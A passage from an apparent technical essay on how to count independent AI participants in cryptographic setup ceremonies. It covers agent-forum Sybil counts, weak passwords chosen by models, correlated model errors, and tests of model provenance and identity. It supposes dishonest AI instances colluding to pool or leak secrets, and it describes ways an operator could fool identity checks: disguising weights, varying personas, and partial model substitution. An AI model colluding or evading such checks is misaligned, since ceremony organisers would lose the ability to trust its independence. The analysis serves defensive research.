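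A signature from a known Ethereum address is better, since a coordinator cannot forge one without the address's key. But some clients didn't support signatures, so a missing one was not suspicious. A signature also shows only that someone with the key approved the entry, and that person may own other addresses.

Exclusion is harder to prove because, when someone complains publicly that they never got a turn, outsiders can't easily tell whether the person met a dishonest coordinator, a crowded server or a faulty browser, or is lying. The audit of Ethereum's coordinating software was partly meant to check that it did not inadvertently censor anyone. A code audit provides little evidence about deliberate censorship, because an operator can run a modified version or block people before they reach the program.

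Another remedy is to replace the coordinator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and that no single party controls. Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues (2022), in *Powers-of-Tau to the People*, built such a ceremony on Ethereum. The contract accepts any update that passes the usual validity checks, whoever sends it. But Ethereum charges for the computation, and even a small set of about 1,000 parameters cost $315 per contribution.

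*Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by postponing the expensive check that the parameters have the right form. The contract assumes that an update is well formed. Anyone who finds a fault can submit a short proof, and the contract then returns to the last valid version. This allows sets of up to 32,768 parameters, about 16 times as many as before. Contributors can also send their updates to an operator, who combines them into one transaction so that the contributors share the fee.

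These designs make it hard to turn people away, but they don't stop anyone from contributing many times. At $315 each, 1,000 identities would cost $315,000, which an attacker could afford if they hoped to steal much more. Making contributions cheaper helps honest people join, but it helps a Sybil attacker add identities just as much. Ng and colleagues still assume that at least one contributor is honest.

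### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, make it easy to fill a network with active identities. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect organisations' agents to deal increasingly with unknown agents, including in open environments with no central authority. Douceur's result applies directly to such environments.

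Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the forum's database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple loop, because the site did not limit the rate of registration. It also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

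The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show how the agents were distributed. If 16,999 owners had one agent each, the remaining owner would have had 1,483,001, or 99% of the total, and would have won any vote among the agents. A one-honest-participant guarantee would have been much less vulnerable, because any of the 16,999 other owners could still have contributed honestly.

The 17,000 figure is also an unreliable count of the people involved. Some people may have had several owner accounts, which would make the true number lower. But *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents could register without a link to a human operator, so the owner list may have missed other people who ran agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) also reports that the site had no mechanism for detecting coordination among agents run from the same account.

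*Form Without Function* (2026), a later study, used public profiles and reached a very different conclusion. It examined 106,916 accounts on the social network X that were linked to Moltbook agents, and found that 99.99% of them had exactly one agent. It inferred that there were no bot farms and that each agent had a separate human behind it. But one person can open many X accounts. In the same data, 71% of the accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers. Real people who opened an account just to register an agent would leave this pattern, but so would one controller with thousands of empty accounts, and the profiles can't show which it was. Wiz could link many agents to one owner because it had seen Moltbook's private records.

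Those records also contained the secret key that each agent used to identify itself to the site. Anyone who had found the records could have posted under any of the 1.5 million names. Moltbook fixed the flaw about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. If a ceremony had relied on these keys to identify its contributors, a single intruder could have submitted every contribution, no matter how many people had registered the agents.

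## When many AI instances count as one participant

Even if Moltbook had verified a separate human owner for every agent, many of the agents could have been running the same AI model. A model consists mainly of weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can start as many instances as their hardware allows, each with its own context and conversation. If a thousand instances contributed to a setup ceremony, there might be only one chance that a participant is honest, or a thousand separate chances.

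### Five ways to count

Organisers could count one participant per instance, set of weights, model lineage, original developer or operator. A model's lineage is the chain of weights, training data and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) from which it descends. An operator runs an instance and writes its instructions, and so controls it.

These counts differ when two rival banks each run a copy of the same model, when one company runs two unrelated models from different developers, and when two firms fine-tune the same model and each runs its own version.

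| Unit | Rival banks, one model | One company, two models | Two fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sets of weights | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lineages | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Original developers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Operators | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Counting instances gives two participants in every case, but a single cause could make both fail. The banks won't share their secrets with each other, but a fault in the model could expose both banks' secrets. The company can read both secrets from its own machines, however different the models are. The two firms may each have trained some faults out of the original model, but any fault that neither removed affects both versions. Counting operators doesn't reveal the danger in the first and third cases, and counting weights, lineages or developers doesn't reveal it in the second.

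If the banks use the model through its developer's servers, the developer may also see their secrets. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, points out that when someone asks a hosted model for a password, the provider knows the password too. It may also end up in a log file on the user's computer. Even a properly random secret would reach the developer if the agent ran a command that printed it into the conversation. Banks that ran the model on their own machines would avoid sending secrets to the developer.

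Organisers can get a better count by finding the fewest causes that could make every instance fail. They can list each instance's operator and model, then look for the smallest set of operators and models that includes the operator or the model of every instance. Suppose company X runs one instance of each of ten models, and ten other companies each run one instance of the first model. There are 20 instances, 11 operators and 10 models. But a dishonest company X and a fault in the first model would together make every instance fail, so two causes are enough to make the ceremony fail.

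Organisers can check this number by finding the largest group of instances in which no two share an operator or a model. Here the group has two members, for example X's instance of its second model and another company's instance of the first. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that the size of this group always equals the number of causes needed when each item has two attributes, as here. If organisers add a third attribute, such as the hosting company, the group may be smaller than the number of causes needed but never larger, so its size is still a safe minimum.

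This method counts each of the three cases in the table as one participant if the fine-tuned versions count as the same model. Whether they should count as the same model depends on how much the fine-tuning changed them.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose that all operators and machines are sound, so only the model matters. An observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is honest, meaning that its instances would meet all four conditions for honesty. Otherwise, its instances follow a plan to pool their secrets. If the instances always act alike, the chance that none is honest is 10%, however many there are.

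Now suppose that each copy of a dishonest model has a 5% chance of departing from the plan and behaving honestly, independently of the other copies. The chance that none of N copies is honest is then

0.1 × 0.95^N.

For 100 copies, this is about 0.0006. The last column of the table below adds a 10% chance that something removes the variation, so that every copy of a dishonest model follows the plan.

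| Copies | Always act alike | 5% depart independently | 5% depart, but 10% chance of no variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.0100 |

With that 10% chance, the risk cannot fall below 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Two unrelated models would also bring the risk to 0.01 if each independently had a 90% chance of being honest, and three would bring it to 0.001. Without the 10% chance, it would take 90 copies of one model to reach 0.001, or 459 if copies departed from the plan only 1% of the time.

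A copy that departs from the plan helps only if it then meets all the conditions. For example, a copy that fails to send its secret to the others doesn't protect the trapdoor if the secret was predictable. If the copies were voting, a 5% departure rate would be almost useless, because about 95 of 100 would still vote according to the plan.

### Fifty requests for a password

*Vibe Password Generation*, published by the security company Irregular in February 2026, shows how much copies of a model vary when they have to produce something random. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 fresh conversations and got 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times, three others came up twice each, and the remaining 26 came up once each. Two of these conversations picked at random have a 13% chance of having produced the same password.

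Even the passwords that differed had a lot in common. All 50 contained L, 9, m, 2, $ and #, and none repeated a character. More than half began with a capital G.

Each additional bit of entropy, or unpredictability, doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so a password with 20 bits takes about a million. A random 16-character password would have about 98 bits, but Irregular estimated that Claude's had only 27. Even this is probably too high, because the calculation treats the characters as unrelated. Entropy is also an average, so it doesn't show that an attacker who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time.

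OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often suggested several passwords in one reply. Among the first suggestions from 50 conversations, only one password appeared twice, but 44 began with a lowercase v and 20 with the same seven characters, `vQ7!mZ2`. OpenAI's interface shows the probabilities of the top candidates for the next character, so Irregular could estimate the entropy of one 20-character password more directly. It was about 20 bits instead of more than 120. The model had given one of the characters a 99.7% probability. Google's Gemini 3 Flash didn't repeat any password in 50 conversations, but 41 of the passwords began with K or k.

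A setting called temperature controls how often a model produces less likely outputs. The tests used a temperature of 0.7, which a coding agent had written into the test scripts and the researchers didn't notice at first. The most common password came up in all ten tries at temperature zero, and still came up in two of ten at 1.0, the highest temperature Claude allows.

Coding agents can avoid the problem by running a secure generator such as the one in OpenSSL, but they don't always. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually made up a password when it used the older Opus 4.5 model. With Opus 4.6 it usually ran a generator, but changing "generate" to "suggest" in the request made it invent a password instead. Google's agent did the same when the wording changed. OpenAI's agent, Codex, invented passwords several times even at its highest reasoning setting.

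Users may not know that an agent is choosing a secret. Irregular found that some agents often generated passwords securely when asked to set up a "secure" database server. When the request left out the word "secure" and a later request asked for an administrator account, the agents sometimes made up the password.

GitGuardian extended the test to 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were distinct, the lowest share of any model tested. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, though their passwords followed clear patterns. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used the same six characters in 96% of its passwords. One four-character string appeared in an average of 13% of the passwords from four providers' models.

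Both tests used models available by spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. GitGuardian also examined 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classified about 28,000 as probably made by language models and concluded that the problem was not widespread.

### What makes copies act alike

Copies of a model can differ because the software picks at random among likely outputs or because they have different instructions, files or tools. Either kind of variation can easily disappear. In the password tests, a temperature of zero removed the random variation, and one word in the request changed how several agents chose their secrets. If a thousand operators copied instructions containing that word from a popular guide, it would affect all their agents.

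An update can also change every copy at once. When Claude Code moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the way it usually generated passwords improved for everyone who updated. A harmful change could spread just as quickly.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error its copies share. They put 529 questions to 15 fairly small open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and collected about 2.5 million answers. The questions asked for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

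They split each error into two parts: the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder specific to one answer. In the typical model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors. If two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of N copies' answers is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers with the same individual accuracy. With ρ = 0.906, thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent ones. In the experiment, asking thirty copies instead of one typically reduced the error by only 1.7%.

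The remainders varied independently, as they should if they come from random choices. But some test runs used different versions of the prompt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored this difference, remainders within a team correlated by as much as 0.65 for one model, because all members of a team had received the same version.

Greater variation in the copies' answers didn't make the teams much more accurate. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 spread the answers more than four times as widely but changed the error of a ten-copy team by at most about 1%. When copies could read their teammates' answers and revise their own, the differences within a team shrank by 93%, while the shared error stayed the same.

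The 5% departure rate in the earlier calculation therefore needs evidence about how copies treat their secrets. A hundred copies that all follow the same dishonest plan are no safer than one, even if each describes the plan differently.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's result still allows for thirty copies to give a ceremony more protection than 1.1 participants would, because a ceremony needs only one honest participant, while an average needs most of the errors to cancel out. In the example with 5% departures, the correlation between two copies' honesty is 0.94. By the formula above, 100 copies would count as only 1.06 independent ones, yet they reduce the chance that nobody is honest from 0.095 with one copy to 0.0006. A ceremony can therefore be very safe despite high correlation if the departures are real and independent.

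### What invented secrets would do to a ceremony

An AI agent that uses a standard ceremony client can safely make up the text it enters, because the client mixes that text with random bytes from the operating system. It is dangerous for an agent to make up the whole secret, whether it types the secret in or writes it into the code of a new client. Organisers might even encourage agents to write new clients, since they want separately written ones.

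Models put made-up secrets into programs. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company Invicti used various models to generate 20,656 web applications. Although the prompts called for many different themes, programming languages and frameworks, and the temperature varied too, each model tended to reuse its own set of passwords and keys. Several models used the key `supersecretkey`, which appeared in 1,182 applications, so two clients written by different models could contain the same secret. Similarly, the AI-written programs in the repeat of the 1986 experiment shared mistakes across developers.

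Suppose 1,000 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 contribute to a ceremony and derive their secrets from passwords like those in Irregular's test. About 360 would use the same password. In a ceremony like Ethereum's, the repeats would be visible in the transcript.

To learn the trapdoor, an attacker would need all 1,000 secrets. They could build a lookup table, as for Debian's weak secrets, by asking the same model for passwords. A table made from Irregular's 50 passwords would not be enough. Because 26 of the 50 appeared only once, the next password has about a 52% chance of being new, according to a standard statistical estimate (the Good–Turing method). The table would therefore cover about 48% of contributions. With ten contributions per ceremony, it would cover all ten in only about one ceremony in 1,500.

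| Share of the model's passwords in the table | Chance of covering 10 contributions | Chance of covering 1,000 contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.06% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The ceremony's safety depends on the model's rarest passwords, because a single one missing from the table protects the trapdoor. A determined attacker would therefore generate likely passwords rather than rely on collecting samples. GitGuardian built simple statistics of how one character follows another in each model's passwords, and notes that common password-cracking programs can use them to produce likely candidates. A list matching Irregular's estimate of 27 bits would have 2²⁷, or about 134 million, candidates, and checking them all at 1,000 multiplications a second would take about 37 hours. The list might still miss some rare passwords, but organisers couldn't count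 on that.

The attacker would also need to know roughly how the agents were prompted. More than half of Irregular's passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 began with a capital letter, whereas GitGuardian reports that its passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lowercase one. The difference probably comes from the wording or settings. But if all the agents followed public instructions at a temperature of zero, they would no longer produce the rarer passwords, and one guess could reveal all 1,000 secrets.

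### Similar mistakes in different models

Organisers could replace copies with models from different developers. Several studies have looked at how far such models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used published answers from 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. Each model had answered more than 12,000 questions. On Helm, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Random picking is a low standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones too.

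More accurate models made more similar mistakes. According to the study's statistical model, two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to 74%. Choosing the most accurate models can therefore make a group less varied, even if the models come from different developers.

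Models from different developers can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Organisers who counted participants by developer would have counted these models as two.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula above, averaging the three models is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3.

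The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since the events were already over. Leaving out the most suspicious questions hardly changed the correlation. But some of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, they will both be 50 points too high or both 50 points too low, even if neither made a mistake. Spiro compares the result with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on other forecasts, so the comparison is only rough.

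Fortuna and Bertalanič compared copies of a model with different models on the same questions. Errors in single answers correlated at 0.906 between two copies of a model and at 0.591 between different models. At those correlations, thirty copies would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent models, and thirty different models to about 1.65. In practice, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using teams of copies. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

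### Why findings on family effects differ

If models from the same family make more similar mistakes, organisers have a reason to count families rather than instances. The studies differ on how large this effect is.

| Study | Pairs of models | Effect of being related |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 60,726 | Same developer adds 6.6 points to agreement, same base architecture 7.6 |
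| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 2,485 | Same developer adds 2.2 points |
| Kim and colleagues, job applications | 190 | Same developer adds 0.021 to the correlation, not significant |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 105 | Correlation of 0.833 within families and 0.825 between them, not significant |
| Spiro | 3 | Not testable, since each model had a different developer |

In the job-application test, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones.

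One reason for the disagreement is the number of pairs. With only 105 or 190 pairs, an effect of a few hundredths is hard to distinguish from chance, so failing to find one is not good evidence that it doesn't exist. But the large samples are less precise than they look, because each Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs and the pairs therefore aren't independent.

The studies also compared different kinds of related models. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many models that individuals made by fine-tuning a larger developer's model, as in the third case at the start of this section, and these can have nearly the same weights. Fortuna and Bertalanič used few models this closely related. Counting by brand, 21 of their 22 same-family pairs consist of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which range from 3 to 72 billion parameters and span several generations. The correlation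 was 0.871 for pairs of the same generation, compared with 0.824 for other pairs. Chance alone would produce a difference of that size about 2% of the time, but this was one of many comparisons.

The studies also used different measures. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer, adjusting for accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how far off numerical estimates were, and compared families without adjusting for accuracy. Some of their questions had extremely large or small answers, and all the models tended to be wrong in the same direction on these. This raised the correlation for every pair and may have hidden a small difference between families.

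The results are compatible with models being modestly more similar within a family than across families, especially when they are close relatives. If so, counting families would be better than counting instances, but most of the similarity these studies measured also exists between models from different families.

### Shared mistakes and shared dishonesty

These three studies measured ratings or answers to questions, but a ceremony depends on how participants treat a secret. Two models may both overestimate a quantity because they learned from similar text, yet differ in whether they would pass a secret to someone else. Models that make very different factual mistakes may also both leak secrets, because their developers trained them as agents on the same flawed examples.

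Suppose that two models each have a 10% chance of being dishonest, and that φ is the correlation between the two possibilities. The chance that both are dishonest is

0.01 + 0.09φ.

This is 1% if φ is 0, 6.4% if φ is 0.6, and 10% if φ is 1. The studies report correlations of about 0.6 and 0.8 for mistakes, but there is no good reason to use either number for φ.

Measuring φ would also be harder. Kim and colleagues could compare a pair of models on thousands of questions, but if dishonesty is a lasting property of a model, researchers who test the same pair a thousand times mainly learn about those two models. To learn whether dishonesty in one model makes it more likely in another, they would need many pairs, including some with at least one dishonest model. They would also have to give the models realistic opportunities to keep, leak or erase a secret.

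The password tests are more relevant here than the studies of mistakes, because choosing an unpredictable secret is one of the conditions for honesty. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sometimes made up secrets themselves when they could have run a secure generator, which suggests a shared weakness in meeting this condition. The tests did not cover whether the agents would leak a secret or fail to erase it.

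## What outputs and weights can reveal about independence

Organisers can't easily measure how likely two AI participants are to fail together, but they can look for signs of a common origin. They can compare the participants' writing, examine their models' weights, or ask them test questions.

### Two reports that agree

Suppose organisers ask two AI agents whether a ceremony's client program is safe, and both answer yes. Safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 70% of the time. If the second agent copied the first, its answer adds no information, and the organisers should be 70% confident that the program is safe. If the agents judged independently, both would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The organisers' confidence should then be 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%.

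The organisers see the same two answers in either case. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports can give the right confidence in both cases, even if it accounts for the agents' reliability. The best compromise is a confidence of about 77.2%, which is off by 7.2 points in either case. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to the reports already received, regardless of who wrote it or how it is worded.

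A report that shares a source with another can still be useful, because a second reader may catch a figure that the first one misread. But readers of a single source cannot together extract more information than it contains.

### Thirty-two readers of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each agent read a short memo about a fictional company and had to work out its total revenue. The memo described the revenue of three segments: the first as an amount, the second as a percentage of the first, and the third as growth over the previous quarter. The memos contained random errors, typically about 50 on a true revenue that averaged 500, so agents who read the same memo shared the same error.

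A naive method combined the reports as if they were independent and produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report, but 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Averaging 32 reports reduced the typical error by only about 10%, but the method narrowed its interval as though each report were based on a different memo.

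With 16 reports on one memo, the interval contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time. When each of the 16 agents had a separate memo, this rose to 92.7%, so the number of reports did not by itself cause the low coverage. A method that was given the source memo for each report also reached 92.7%.

Knowing the sources wasn't quite enough when agents shared a memo, because they also tended to misread it in the same way. The better-informed method's intervals then contained the truth as little as 85% of the time. Bara estimated the correlation between the agents' reading errors at 0.72. At that level, any number of agents reading one memo provide at most about as much information as 1.2 agents with a memo each. If their reading errors had been independent, the limit would have been about three agents. Intervals from a method that allowed for the correlation contained the truth between 94.0%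 and 95.3% of the time. Bara added this method after seeing the simpler one fall short, but estimated the correlation from separate data.

Some systems try to spot copied reports by their wording. Bara tested a filter that grouped similar explanations and counted the groups. Each test used four reports, on either one memo or four. A program replaced the agents' explanations with text in similar or different styles. Different styles raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero.

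Changing how similar two explanations had to be for the filter to group them didn't solve the problem. At every setting, the filter made at least one of two mistakes at least 84.6% of the time. It either grouped similarly worded reports on different memos or separated differently worded reports on the same memo. Bara calls replacing the explanations a deliberately artificial stress test. The experiment shows that such a filter can fail badly, but not how often it would fail on ordinary reports.

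The reasoning behind the theorem applies to ceremonies, since a transcript looks the same whether one controller or many strangers drew the secrets. These percentages don't apply to the secrecy of a trapdoor, because contributions to a ceremony aren't estimates. The experiments apply more directly to the reasons people give for trusting a ceremony. If 32 AI agents audit a client against the same faulty specification, their 32 approvals may provide little more evidence than one.

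### Comparing weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which can reveal a shared origin that the outputs don't show. Training from scratch gradually adjusts random weights, while fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from separate random weights.

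The tests rely on the order of a model's hidden units, the calculating elements inside each layer. Each block of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them. Reordering these units along with their connections does not change the model's answers, and the usual training methods treat every position alike. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that started separately to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

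The simplest version of the test has four steps.

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, comparing units in the same position.
2. Shuffle the first model's units at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 results to compare with the original one.
4. Find the original result's rank among all 100.

If the models started separately, the original order is as likely to come first as any shuffled one, which gives it a 1% chance. This 1% is the test's p-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance. With only three hidden units, there would be six possible orders, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of one in six.

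A faster version needs no shuffling. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the partners are in the same positions. The distribution of such matches among random pairings is known, so a formula gives the p-value. The test combines the p-values from all the model's blocks. Both versions are valid whatever data the models were trained on, because the argument depends only on the random starting weights.

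Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same architecture. The tests detected all 69 related pairs, and the faster version gave each of them a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. They detected the relationship even after extensive fine-tuning. Llemma's developers, for example, had trained it on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount Meta had used to train its parent, Llama 2. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

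Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but by one standard measure its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two separately trained models did.

Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem than fine-tuning. Anyone who has a model's weights can reorder the units, or rotate and rescale the weights in ways that cancel out, without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 this way and compared it with the original. Two forms of the faster test gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, as they might for unrelated models.

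Their more robust test ignores the units' positions. In Llama and similar models, each unit combines two signals from separate tables of weights. Someone who reorders the units has to reorder both tables in the same way to preserve the model's answers. The test pairs the two models' units once using the first signal and again using the second, then checks whether the pairings agree. Both pairings recover the same reordering if the models are related, but agree only by chance if they are not.

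This test recognised the disguised models. It also linked Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, to its parent, whichever of the 32 examined layers the researchers retrained from scratch. It has no proven false-alarm rate, although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked the way valid p-values should. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can list every possible disguise, so an untested one might still evade the test.

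The tests also define independence narrowly. They count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even if both learned from the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The tests classified the models as independent, which is correct under this definition. A ceremony's organisers would still have reason to worry, because both models could have learned to leak secrets from the shared data.

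### Traces of the training order

Many developers keep their weights private, but a developer can still recognise descendants of its own model by querying them, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues show in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). Their method works because language models memorise text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text.

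1. The developer takes a random sample of passages from its training data and notes when its model saw each one.
2. It finds out how probable each passage is according to the suspect model.
3. It adjusts for how probable the passage is according to an unrelated model, because some passages are easier for any model to predict.
4. It checks whether passages from later in training tend to score higher.

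If the developer shuffled its data, an unrelated model's scores can match the training order only by chance, even if that model learned from the same passages. With five passages, the scores would rise in exactly that order once in 120 times. In practice, the correlation between scores and training order is much weaker than in this example, between 0.001 and 0.1, so each test used between 100,000 and five million passages.

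Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In three of those six, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also revealed an apparent labelling error. The documentation for one Pythia model said it was trained on a dataset without duplicates, but its scores matched the training order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

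The test requires the training data and the order in which the model saw it, which companies may not want to disclose for legal or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could release the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Organisers who wanted to check a group of participants would need these records for every model that might be a common ancestor.

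The tester also has to query the suspect model, ideally through an interface that reports probabilities. If the interface returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from the replies. Doing this with three million passages and one reply to each gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. The researchers estimated that a typical test using reported probabilities would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

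Another version of the method needs only text that the suspect has already produced. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to retrain several copies of the original model on reshuffled data. The tester cannot use it on a ceremony's transcript, which consists of numbers rather than text from a model.

### Identifying a model through its interface

Organisers who have neither weights nor training records can still try to identify a model by asking it simple questions. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models from their answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". Most models give the same few popular answers, but each also tends to repeat certain unusual ones. For example, one model may answer "petrichor" when asked for a smell, while most others answer "lavender".

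Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to 96 questions. The method then attributes a new set of answers to the model for which they are most probable.

| Questions, with one answer to each | Exact model identified |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. The method can choose only among models it has on record, so it would misidentify an unknown model as a known one.

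Parikh then spent $7.20 testing 96 services that offered 13 open models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One service that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. Another mismatch was consistent with the advertised model running with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained.

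A close match doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Among the 94 models, Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, but Parikh concludes only that they answer alike. Shared training data could also explain such similarities. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), another paper on identifying models from very short answers, cites research showing that shared training data gives models shared habits.

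Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier similarity test to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. The two models scored 0.80 for similarity, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its own fine-tuned descendant. The test would have wrongly declared the two models related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

### When one model looks like two

Other tests check whether a service behaves exactly like a trusted copy of the model it advertises. *DiFR* (2025) describes the two main approaches. One compares a set of the service's replies with a set from the trusted copy, character by character or token by token. The other ranks each of the service's replies among about 100 from the trusted copy, according to their probability under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

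These tests suit customers who want to check that they are getting exactly the model they paid for. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is meant to detect any observable difference, including those from compressed weights, fine-tuning or hidden instructions. Two instances of the same model can fail the test just because their operators gave them different instructions, so organisers who want to count participants need to be careful with such results.

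Tests of whether a service runs the model it advertises often reject honest services. According to Parikh, earlier research found that hidden instructions made two such tests do this 67% and 53% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that differences in the software that runs a model were enough to produce false results. Parikh's own audit found 22 services whose answers differed significantly from those of other services advertising the same model, but 18 of them were still recognisable as that model.

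Passing a test isn't conclusive either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service runs the advertised model, because the test covers only the sampled replies. A provider could use the advertised model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a method designed to catch this kind of partial substitution. The tester runs the advertised model locally and measures how improbable each of the service's replies is under that model. After adjusting for settings such as temperature, which affect all replies, the tester counts the replies that are still extremely improbable.

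With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Two older tests, adapted to the same conditions, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison. But in one combination, where the substitute was an earlier release of the advertised model, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

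An operator who wants to cheat in a ceremony will try to make one model look like several. The simplest way is to give each instance different instructions. In Parikh's tests, which used 31 questions with two answers each, telling a model it was "Ava, a friendly assistant" reduced correct identifications from 98% to 86%. Parikh also cites research by Chen and colleagues in which a one-sentence instruction about tone cut a score for detecting copies from 0.978 to 0.547. A more determined operator could recognise the organisers' test questions and send each instance's questions to a different model.

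### Why finding no link is weak evidence

A single shared trace can be enough to show that two models are related. To prove them independent, organisers would have to rule out every shared cause that could make both fail, and each test covers only a few of these causes.

| Evidence of a link | What it supports | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording in reports | A possible common source | The same source in different words |
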